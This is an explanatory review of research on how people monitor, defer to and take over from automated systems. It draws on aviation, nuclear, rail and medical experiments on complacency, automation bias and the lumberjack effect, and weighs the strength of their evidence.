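In an invented example, a plant operator has an automatic controller that keeps a tank from overflowing. At any moment there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the controller has failed unnoticed. A glance at the level gauge would catch 80 percent of such failures, and an overflow costs $50,000. Each glance therefore saves an average of $4 (0.0001 × 0.8 × $50,000), so it is worth making if it takes $1 worth of attention from the operator's other work. The table varies one or two of these assumptions at a time.

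| Situation | Chance of failure | Chance of catching it | Loss | Value of a check | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet shift | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | $50,000 | $4.00 | $1 | Yes |
| Busy shift | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | $50,000 | $4.00 | $6 | No |
| Gauge is hard to read | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | $50,000 | $0.50 | $1 | No |
| More reliable controller | 1 in 100,000 | 80% | $50,000 | $0.40 | $1 | No |
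| More reliable controller, toxic contents, busy shift | 1 in 100,000 | 80% | $5 million | $40.00 | $6 | Yes |

The last row is closest to aviation. A very reliable system can still need frequent checks if its failure would be catastrophic. The hard-to-read gauge supports Moray and Inagaki's point about design, because it is sensible for the operator to ignore it, so the fault lies with whoever chose the gauge.

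The formula also fits the 1993 results quite well. Participants who had no other task gave up almost nothing by checking the gauges, and they did check. With three jobs, every glance took time from steering. An engine fault simulated on a personal computer could not hurt anyone, so participants may have been right to concentrate on the marker. Airline pilots have much more to lose, so it is risky to infer from the experiment that they check too little.

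But people act on how likely they think a failure is. If the plant operator believes failures are ten times rarer than they are, a glance worth $4 will seem worth 40 cents, and they will stop checking, which is reasonable given their belief but still a mistake. Strickland and colleagues' findings suggest that such misjudgements are common when a machine's reliability changes without warning, as when the weather degrades a sensor.

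People also don't seem to check most often where the formula implies they should. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) describes an experiment in which 96 people watched three automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable. The worst display failed six times as often as the best, so it deserved more attention if the other terms were equal. Eye tracking showed that people divided their attention about equally, and their detection of failures hardly varied with reliability. They may have judged the system as a whole instead of each display separately. Heavier workload made them worse at catching failures. They also overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, which, unlike misses, give people something to examine.

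Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated an ideal pattern of checking for a flight simulation with one automated task. In their model, the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. This can be consistent with the formula, which determines whether a check is worthwhile, because the right interval between checks also depends on how long a fault stays visible. If every fault disappears after ten seconds and catching one is well worth a glance, the person should look about every ten seconds, whether faults are common or fairly rare.

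Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People whose automation stayed highly reliable throughout checked less efficiently than the others, which supports the claim that they monitored poorly. However, they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency was not the explanation. People who are still working out how to divide their attention would improve in the same way.

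### Is complacency a "folk model"?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004) criticized the concept of complacency more broadly in *Human factors and folk models*. It was their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific explanation. They made the familiar objection that such models only swap one label for another, but also argued that no evidence could prove the models wrong and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to spend less effort inferring states of mind and more describing what people do.

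Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that the field's main concepts rest on a large body of experiments. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, model them on computers, and distinguish them from good or bad performance. They also rejected the claim that the concepts are unfalsifiable. However, they set out to defend situation awareness, mental workload and trust, but not complacency, which was the main example in the attack. The best support for the concept of complacency comes from the experiments themselves.

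Those experiments address much of the criticism about labels. They describe people by how often they look at a display, how many failures they catch and how much other work they have, rather than as "complacent". Parasuraman and colleagues had already put "complacency" in quotation marks in the title of their 1993 paper. The attention account also predicted that people would miss fewer faults when the gauges were their only task. If they had missed just as many, that would have been strong evidence against the account.

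The charge that claims of complacency can't be disproved is harder to dismiss when someone uses the missed failure itself as proof of complacency. Dekker returned to this problem in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), which applies the psychologist John Flach's earlier warning about circular reasoning to the attention model in the 2010 review. Eye tracking avoids the circularity because it measures how much a person was checking, whether or not they went on to miss a failure. To judge whether that was enough, researchers also need a standard like Bagheri and Jamieson's, but most of the studies that use the word "complacency" never set one. Those studies provide good evidence that people with other work to do catch fewer of an automated system's failures, but they don't show that those people were careless.

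Dekker and Hollnagel were most clearly right that the idea of complacency can be stretched too far. According to Aerossurance, British rail investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75 percent of the track-worker accidents and near misses they examined, going back to 2005. In one near miss, near Doncaster in 2015, a team was walking back from a job beside a line open to trains. They had done the same walk earlier that day without trouble, and they all agreed afterwards that they had been complacent. They had misjudged a risk after getting away with it once, but they had no automated system to monitor, so the engine-gauge experiments can't explain what they did.

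## Why do people follow wrong advice from a machine?

People who follow wrong advice from a machine usually either don't look at the contrary evidence or look at it without taking it in. They seldom weigh it and reject it. Early simulator studies showed that even trained pilots follow wrong advice in this way, which is called a commission error. Later experiments explained why by logging every reading a person opened.

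### The wrong engine and the false fire

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, reported a simulation in which crews had to shut down an engine using either a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. With that checklist, 75 percent of pilots shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 percent of those using paper.

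This gap is stronger evidence if the study had more crews. Suppose each group had four, so that three crews made the error with the electronic checklist and one with paper. If the type of checklist made no difference and four of the eight crews were going to err anyway, at least three of those four would be in the electronic group by chance about a quarter of the time. With 40 crews in each group, chance would almost never produce such a gap.

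In the same simulation, some crews carried out the steps from memory and others read them from a checklist. Working from memory also discouraged crews from gathering information. Trust in machines can't explain this, since no machine was giving the steps. Crews may gather less information when the next action is already supplied because they have less reason to ask what is wrong with the aircraft.

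*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes a 1998 experiment with pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computer displays in place of most dials. The pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), every pilot shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire.

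If all of just 20 pilots had shut down the engine, that would still suggest that at least 86 percent of similar pilots would do so. But every pilot in the experiment had the automated warning, and the comparison was between different instructions about accountability. The experiment therefore can't show how many would have shut down the engine if, for example, a colleague had mistakenly reported a fire. Shutting it down may also have been a sensible precaution, because an airliner can fly with one engine off and a real fire could destroy the plane.

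Caution is a less convincing explanation for what the pilots remembered. Afterwards, 67 percent recalled signs confirming the fire that had not been there. Researchers call this phantom memory. The pilots may have believed they saw those signs at the time, or they may have filled them in later, when someone asked them to explain a decision that made sense only if the signs were present. Either way, a crew could honestly tell an accident investigator that their checks had found signs no instrument showed.

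### Wrong advice about ice

Ice can cause a stall in an aircraft's wing or in its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. The two kinds of stall need nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had pilots fly into simulated ice with either of two decision support systems or with no aid. One system showed where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do.

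Accurate advice led to fewer stalls than flying without an aid, but wrong advice raised the stall rate to 88.89 percent. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that pilots with wrong advice did worse than those with none, and that the harm was greater when the aid recommended actions. The stall rate equals eight out of nine, and its decimals suggest more precision than a small experiment can give. In a group of nine, one fewer stall would lower the rate to 78 percent.

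This is better evidence that the advice itself did harm than the fire warning was, because the unaided pilots faced the same problem and did better. Most of the evidence against the advice came from how the aircraft moved and how the controls felt. Pilots can't recheck a vibration as they can a gauge, so some may have followed the aid because they were unsure what they had felt.

### What an imperfect aid gains and costs

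*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared 80 students on a simple simulated flight, half of them with a computer aid and half without. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and responded when any of several gauges went into a red zone. Those with the aid knew that it sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

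The table shows how many of the 100 events students handled correctly, on average. The figure for unaided students on the last six events is inferred from their total.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no warning | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

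Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while unaided students missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65 percent of its wrong instructions. Of the 39 students analysed, nine followed all six wrong instructions and one followed none.

Students with the aid did better overall than those without it. The abstract of the published paper says that unaided students outperformed them, which is true of the 12 events where the aid failed. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses when it was right and about 6 fewer when it failed. If they had relied on it just as heavily, its benefit would have disappeared once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats all mistakes as equal, which would be unreasonable in a cockpit, where one wrong engine shutdown could outweigh many missed map points.

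These students had practised for only ten minutes and had nothing at stake, so the 65 percent figure is weak evidence of how often a professional would follow bad advice. The comparison between the groups is more useful because, with 40 students in each, a difference between 41 and 3 percent is too large to attribute to chance.

### Looking without seeing

None of these experiments recorded whether people examined the contrary evidence before following the machine. Manzey and colleagues did, using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The readings stayed hidden until a person clicked on them, so the computer logged every check. When a fault occurred, participants had to diagnose it and order the right repair.

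In their first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for a whole session and took a test on the faults before they began. Then 42 worked with one of three diagnostic aids, and 14 worked without one. The researchers told the aided students to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Between 36 and 50 percent of each aided group followed it, 18 people in all, while 13 of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly. The experiment can show that wrong advice did harm, but its groups of 14 were too small to show which aid was worst. In earlier experiments with much the same task, 21 to 75 percent of people followed a wrong diagnosis.

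Of the 18 who followed the aid, seven had skipped part of the check. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to show that the diagnosis was wrong, but they moved through the readings at their normal pace. The people who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, as one would expect of someone who has noticed that something doesn't fit.

A second experiment, with 88 students, tested whether people like these had taken in what they looked at. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and the researchers asked what the readings had shown. Eleven people had accepted it:

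- Six had not checked everything they needed to.
- Four had checked everything but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without giving a clear reason.

Three of the four who could not report the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. This resembles the pilots' phantom memories, although the questions came straight after the decision, which left little time for a memory to change. Only four of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling their checks. Eleven errors are too few to estimate how common each kind is among real operators, but they show that a record of completed checks doesn't prove that anyone was paying attention.

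### Effort, ability and responsibility

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why people follow wrong advice from a machine: relying on it saves effort, they think it is better at the task than they are, and they feel that it shares the responsibility.

The effort explanation assumes that people generally spend no more thought on a decision than it seems to need. If they follow wrong advice because they don't bother to look for other evidence, they should stop making the error when they are shown that evidence. Skitka tested this prediction by asking 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer indicated that one engine was on fire, while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

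The students showed no overall preference for the computer. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01, and most people chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, not because they discount what they find. The result supports that, but the story gave the students an exact reliability percentage for each instrument, which pilots rarely have.

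In two more versions of the test, about a car and a nuclear power station, one source indicated that action was needed and the other that nothing was wrong. People tended to follow the source that indicated a need for action, whether it was the computer or the gauges. In the earlier student experiment, the aid's wrong instructions always required a response, while the gauges often indicated that none was needed. Some of what researchers counted as automation bias may therefore have been a preference for action, and the same could be true of responses to the false fire warning.

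There is also evidence that people overestimate machines. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants predicted that an automated aid would do much better than a human one. Their trust in the automated aid could fall after they saw it make mistakes, but it rose again when the researchers explained why the aid might err, even though participants knew the aid had made twice as many errors as they had.

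People don't seem to need a high opinion of a machine to follow its wrong advice. The students in Skitka's flight experiment followed most of their aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. They thought it was correct about 82 percent of the time, but it was correct 94 percent of the time. But students who believed that the aid made them more accurate did follow more wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.59.

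The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.66, for students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the tasks. This fits research on social loafing, in which people put in less effort in a group than they do alone. A machine may have the same effect as another member of the group. However, the students answered these questions after the flight, so those who had followed the aid all along might have been describing what they did. The same problem applies to the 1998 experiment's finding that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more.

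If sharing responsibility with a machine makes people careless, a second person might make matters worse, but might also catch mistakes. Skitka compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error. On average, participants followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. The co-pilots were also doing multiplication problems to simulate other duties, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from a second person who has time to watch.

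People can also follow a machine's advice deliberately, to limit their own responsibility for a mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about tools that estimate the risk of reoffending. Many didn't think the tools were very reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. People in that position can judge the machine accurately and still follow it, because a mistake made with it will harm them less than one made alone. Their employer or profession would have to change that incentive.

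### Does the effect depend on multitasking?

Human-factors researchers have usually attributed both automation bias and complacency to multitasking. The experiments above mostly can't test this explanation because their participants were already multitasking. Skitka's students were steering, and the life-support operators had to log carbon dioxide levels and click on an icon at random intervals.

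Health-care research casts doubt on the idea that people follow wrong advice only when they are doing several tasks at once. In a 2017 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found automation bias among people with a single task, such as looking for cancer in medical images or interpreting heart traces. In an experiment, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs using a simulated electronic system. Even in the simpler cases, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3 percent and commission errors by 65.8 percent compared with no decision support. Students who made commission errors had looked at less of the information that could have shown the advice to be wrong.

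Watching gauges and judging advice are different jobs, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the 1993 engine-gauge experiment, in which people caught nearly every fault when the gauges were their only task. A doctor with only one prescription to write can still save effort by accepting the computer's answer, because it replaces some of the work of prescribing. Competing tasks may therefore be important for complacency but only aggravate commission errors. Choosing a drug is also only loosely a "single task", since it involves checking doses, allergies and interactions, any of which could take attention from the others.

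### Mental shortcut or over-trust?

Jovchevski and colleagues divide explanations of automation bias into two groups. In one, people use the machine's output as a mental shortcut. In the other, they over-trust the machine, meaning they trust it more than its abilities justify. The shortcut can't easily explain why a person would follow a machine after seeing and understanding evidence against it, but over-trust can.

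The experiments give more support to the shortcut explanation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick argued in 2000 that believing that computers are superior was only weakly related to commission errors when the other information took effort to find. In their earlier work, where that information was easy to see, the belief strongly predicted errors. Trust may therefore matter most when checking takes little effort, which is also when people are best placed to catch a mistake.

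Manzey and colleagues found another sign that people's trust in an aid does not always predict how much they check it. Some of their participants received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. Their trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its original level. Even as their trust recovered, they went on opening about 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent among people who had not seen the aid fail.

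Jovchevski and colleagues think both explanations are right, but about different cases. They use "weak automation bias" for following a machine without checking accessible evidence against it, and "strong automation bias" for following the machine even after paying attention to that evidence. A pathologist who makes a correct estimate and then drops it for an AI system's wrong one shows the strong kind.

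Following a machine against one's own judgement can be rational, even though the machine is sometimes wrong. Suppose a machine is right 95 percent of the time and a person 80 percent of the time, there are only two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 decisions, the machine will be right and the person wrong about 190 times, and the reverse will happen about 40 times. The person should therefore follow the machine whenever they disagree, since it will be right in 83 percent of those cases. An observer who looked only at the 40 cases where the machine was wrong and the person right would see someone repeatedly giving up correct judgements for wrong advice.

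Jovchevski and colleagues reply that over-trust depends on what the machine can do, not on how confident the person feels. In their example, a loan officer tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy, then defers to an AI system that labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people with irregular incomes, like this applicant, so deferring is biased even if the officer lacks confidence. The example works because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the system in this case. It doesn't show that deferring is biased without such a reason, and neither would one bad outcome.

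In a 2024 experiment, people decided whether to cooperate with a partner in a trust game. Among those who had judged the partner very likely to let them down, 6 percent cooperated without advice, and 44 percent cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI system encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. The AI label clearly influenced people, but some may have assumed that the system had information they lacked.

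The objection fails for Skitka's students, who knew that their gauges were always right, so the aid had to be wrong whenever it conflicted with the gauges. It is stronger for the pilots in icing, whose own sense of the aircraft could have misled them.

Jovchevski and colleagues think the distinction between weak and strong bias matters morally. They regard weak bias as a form of negligence when the stakes are high and the person could realistically have checked, so an operator with an unreasonable workload would not be at fault. They think strong bias is troubling because it interferes with people's ability to act on their own judgement, and with their duty to exercise that judgement when others may be harmed. They accept that deferring to a machine can be right when it reliably does better than people and nobody could check its answer in a reasonable time.

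The people who looked at the readings without taking them in don't fit neatly into either category. They opened every reading they were supposed to, so it seems harsh to call them negligent in the same way as someone who never looked. But they didn't defer to the machine over their own judgement either, because they hadn't noticed any conflict between the two.

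## Does more automation make people worse at taking over?

In many laboratory experiments, people are worse at taking over from a machine when it has been doing more of the task. The few studies of professionals in realistic simulators don't clearly show this effect. One possible cause of worse takeovers is that someone who has been watching a machine doesn't know what state the system is in when the machine fails. Another is that, over months or years, they lose the skill to run the system by hand. An hour-long experiment can test only the first cause.

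### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) described how designers often automate a job because they think the operator is unreliable, but leave the operator every task they can't work out how to automate. The operator therefore loses the easy everyday work and keeps the hardest part, dealing with abnormal conditions.

Skilled operators can move a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while beginners overcorrect and make the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that experts who only monitor a plant gradually lose this skill. When they take over, they may make the output swing and be unable to tell whether the fault or their own corrections caused it. They also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

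Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over from a machine within seconds has to make decisions with very little of that knowledge.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was an impossible job for another reason too. If a company installs a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, the person monitoring it can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

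The first people to supervise automated plants had usually learned to run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants relied on these people's manual skills, which later operators would never acquire. The most successful systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators would get almost no practice on the job.

The paper was mainly an argument. It cited experiments on parts of the problem, such as Mackworth's work on vigilance, but none that compared how well people took over from more and less automated systems.

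### Being out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of taking over a task after a machine has been doing it. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested it with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts. When the expert system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions. The amount of awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while working with the system.

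Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People have to consider where they are and what comes next when they work out a route themselves, but they can follow a computer's route without doing so. Competition from other work best explains the missed engine faults in the 1993 experiment, but it can't explain this result because navigation was the participants' only task.

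The finding encouraged a popular design rule that a medium degree of automation is best. Manzey and colleagues explain that many researchers assumed it would provide much of the benefit while keeping the person involved. Endsley later put the problem more strongly in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, arguing that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to and be able to take over. Endsley called this the "automation conundrum".

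### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They were testing whether more automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

The experiments used very different tasks and measures, and few reported effect sizes, so the team converted everything to ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation, counting manual work as 0. They then ranked the results, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference was statistically significant.

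Kendall's tau, a correlation between two sets of ranks, measured how closely the ranking of aids by degree of automation matched their ranking by how well people recovered when the aid failed. Suppose an experiment compares three aids, and people recover best when the least automated aid fails and worst when the most automated one fails. All three pairs of aids fit the prediction that more automation makes recovery worse, so tau is −1. If people instead recover best with the medium aid, next best with the least automated and worst with the most automated, two pairs fit the prediction and one contradicts it. Tau is then (1 − 2) / 3, or −0.33.

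The table shows the average across experiments. A positive number means that the measure rose with more automation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Individual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 | 12 positive, 3 zero, 1 negative |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.337 | 5 negative, 3 about zero, 1 positive |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 5 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |

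There is good evidence that automation helps when it works. The evidence of harm is weaker, partly because fewer experiments measured it. The team also used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Their p-values were about 0.03 for performance after a breakdown and 0.05 for situation awareness. Two-sided tests would roughly double these to 0.06 and 0.10, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

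Ranks also don't show how much harm was done. A delay of one second and a crash count the same if both differences are statistically significant. A small experiment that misses a real effect counts as zero, which could make the average understate the effect.

The awareness figure also mixes experiments that tested what people knew with experiments in which the team inferred poor awareness from errors, such as following wrong advice. Those errors could have other causes, so the figure can't firmly establish that loss of awareness explains why people struggle to take over.

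### Is there a boundary between analysing and choosing?

The team noticed that the harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, much stronger than the −0.337 for all nine experiments.

This makes sense because people tend to remember what they produce themselves better than what they are given. A controller who decides how to separate two aircraft has to think about where both are going, while one who accepts a computer's instruction may not think about this, even if the computer has already pointed out the conflict.

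*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) offers some separate support. In one condition, a computer found and identified a target and the pilot decided whether to release a weapon. In another, the computer did the whole job. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision. But that result is about attention while the automation was working, so it doesn't show that they would have been better at taking over.

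The evidence for the boundary is also much weaker than −0.90 suggests. Six experiments crossed it, but only two of them measured performance by hand after a breakdown, and Manzey worked on both. Without those two, the average for the other seven experiments is about −0.17. The team found the boundary only after looking for patterns in the results. They had tried several other explanations, including participants' expertise and the number of tasks, and the more explanations researchers try, the more likely one is to fit by chance.

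The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis for designers to test. The results don't support a general rule that medium automation is best. The 2014 team rejected that rule because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

### A test with nuclear operators

Most of the 18 experiments used students who had just learned the task. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the four that used other participants and found almost no sign of the predicted harm. In one, military personnel did worse with more automation even while it was working. The icing experiment with airline pilots contributed only to the results for working automation, so it provided no evidence about taking over after a breakdown.

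*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) reported a test with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of three worked through operating procedures at four degrees of automation, with a computer doing from none to most of the work. Each crew worked at all four degrees, in different scenarios.

In each scenario, the crew first spent about half an hour testing valves that relieve pressure in the plant. One valve stuck open, and the procedure system could not continue. The crew was supposed to close another valve to block the leak. Further faults then caused the plant to use its relief valves again, so the stuck valve remained a problem.

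More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at handling the failure, and it did not have the expected effect on workload. Their measured situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues' main objection was that the plant had failed while the aid kept working. A working aid may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They argued that a test of the lumberjack effect would require the procedure system to disappear or give wrong instructions.

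They also pointed out that the study didn't measure performance in routine conditions. Without that measure, it can't show whether automation both improved performance in normal operation and worsened it after a failure. But the study could still test one part of the lumberjack effect, the prediction that people do worse after a failure.

The small number of crews is a more serious limitation. With eight crews, a comparison between two conditions is likely to detect a difference only if that difference is larger than its typical variation from crew to crew. A smaller but dangerous effect could easily be missed. Jamieson and Skraaning later added two more scenarios from the same series of experiments and still found no effect on response time or performance. They calculated that this larger analysis had a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed (its statistical power).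 The result makes a large effect less likely but can't exclude a small one.

The surprising rise in awareness is the least convincing result. After each scenario, operators rated how important several plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their answers with experts' answers. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that nobody has a fully validated awareness measure for this kind of work. That criticism of the whole field is fair, but ratings of importance still don't measure what operators knew at the time.

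The operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues thought these reports deserved more weight, while Jamieson and Skraaning suggested that the crews may have been unused to the new system. Either could be right, but the crews' performance is better evidence of how well they coped than their ratings are.

### What counts as an automation failure?

The dispute resumed in 2024, when a journal published an article by Skraaning and Jamieson on the meaning of "automation failure", along with fifteen commentaries. Skraaning and Jamieson argued that experiments rely too much on the sudden loss of a function. In real accidents, automation may work as designed in a situation its designers did not foresee. It may also hide a broken part by compensating for it until it no longer can. One commentary reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and found only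 two that tested these broader, systemic failures.

This affects how to interpret the nuclear experiment, in which a stuck valve left the procedure system unable to do its job, although the system did not break or give wrong advice. From the crew's point of view, that is a kind of automation failure. Endsley, who defended the lumberjack effect in another commentary, accepted that the stuck valve was representative of many real failures, and so rejected Wickens and colleagues' main objection.

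Endsley also objected that all four scenarios involved a stuck valve, so crews would hardly have been surprised after the first. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the crews did not simply learn the answer, since some never solved the problem and others took much longer in some scenarios than in the rest. But a crew can expect a fault and still find it hard to fix, so this doesn't fully answer the objection. Surprise is central to the out-of-the-loop problem, which concerns people who have had no reason to prepare.

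Endsley also argued that the lumberjack effect is a matter of probability, so a few studies that don't find it can't refute it. Several of those studies were tiny, including one with six participants. The argument is a good defence of the general tendency, but it means giving up the claim that more automation always makes takeover worse. Designers would still need to know when the effect occurs and how large it is, which they can't learn from averages of ranks.

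The laboratory experiments suggest that people who have recently learned a task often do worse when a more automated aid breaks down. The nuclear study is evidence that automating a procedure need not make trained crews much worse at handling a plant fault. It doesn't show how they would respond if the procedure system gave them a wrong instruction, such as to open the wrong valve.

### More automation on the railway

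In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson also studied professionals, six railway signallers in a simulator of the area where they worked. At the highest level of automation, a computer used the timetable to choose routes for trains and resolve conflicts between them. At the middle level, trains followed routes the signaller had set up in advance. At the lowest level, the signaller set every route by hand. After 15 minutes, the researchers closed a station platform, and the signallers had to send trains around it for another 15 minutes.

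The signallers rated their workload every two minutes from 1 to 9, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable.

| Method | Workload before closure | Workload after closure | Score for the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chooses routes | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% |
| Routes set in advance | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% |
| Signaller sets every route | 4.4 | 5.5 | 75% |

After the closure, signallers' workload rose most steeply with the most automation. They had spent much of their time sitting back and watching, and Balfe and colleagues suggest that they suddenly had to get involved and take in more information. Even then, they rated their workload lower than when they set every route by hand on a normal day. The steep rise would matter more if signallers had only seconds to respond.

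This is encouraging evidence for automation that keeps working during a disruption, but it doesn't show what would happen if the automation stopped altogether. Each score also covers the whole session, so the scores don't separate out how well signallers performed after the closure.

### Do pilots forget how to fly?

None of these experiments lasted long enough for anyone to lose a skill. The best evidence on that part of Bainbridge's argument comes from pilots. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which pilots were trained, kept from flying for four months and then tested again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures and keeping track of where the aircraft was.

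Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator to see whether years of automated flying had a similar effect. The pilots had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer, turned off. None practised navigating with older radio equipment instead of the flight computer.

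The table shows some of the errors the pilots made without these aids. The first two rows are from flying by hand along a route already in the flight computer, and the others are from navigating without that computer.

| Task | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on course during arrival | 1 of 48 | 2% |
| Keeping to the assigned altitude during arrival | 5 of 48 | 10% |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 | 25% |
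| Recognizing the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 | 44% |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 | 38% |

Only one pilot completed the navigation test without a significant error. Most could still operate the old radio equipment, but they made mistakes when they didn't consult the chart, work out where they were or decide what came next. The flight computer normally helps with all three.

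Partial automation didn't always help. After abandoning a landing, pilots missed their target speed on 12 of 32 occasions when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle, compared with 2 of 32 when they had neither. Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots sometimes misunderstood the automatic throttle when they used it without the autopilot.

The researchers also gave the pilots faulty instruments and turned off the system that normally warns them. When the altimeter was wrong, all 16 pilots remarked on a problem, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. In another test, every airspeed reading was wrong, a problem the crew of Air France 447 also faced in 2009. All but one pilot flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered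 the nose as they should, but only five added power.

These results fit Bainbridge's concern about knowledge and diagnosis better than her concern about controlling the machine, since the pilots' handling skills held up fairly well. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group who flew with less automation. Some of the navigation tasks may always have been harder than holding a course. The co-pilot, who was working with the researchers, also gave no advice, so the error rates are probably higher than for a normal crew.

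The researchers regularly asked pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (correlation 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills by following what the automation does, and lose them if they let it work unattended. Some pilots may also have made more mistakes just because they were distracted that day. Testing the same pilots several years apart could help separate these explanations.

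Concern about these skills now extends to private flying. On 16 November 2026, the US General Aviation Joint Safety Committee warned that relying on autopilots and hand-flying less can contribute to accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports that about 40 of these accidents happen in a typical year and about half are fatal. The committee also credited better cockpit technology with helping to reduce them.

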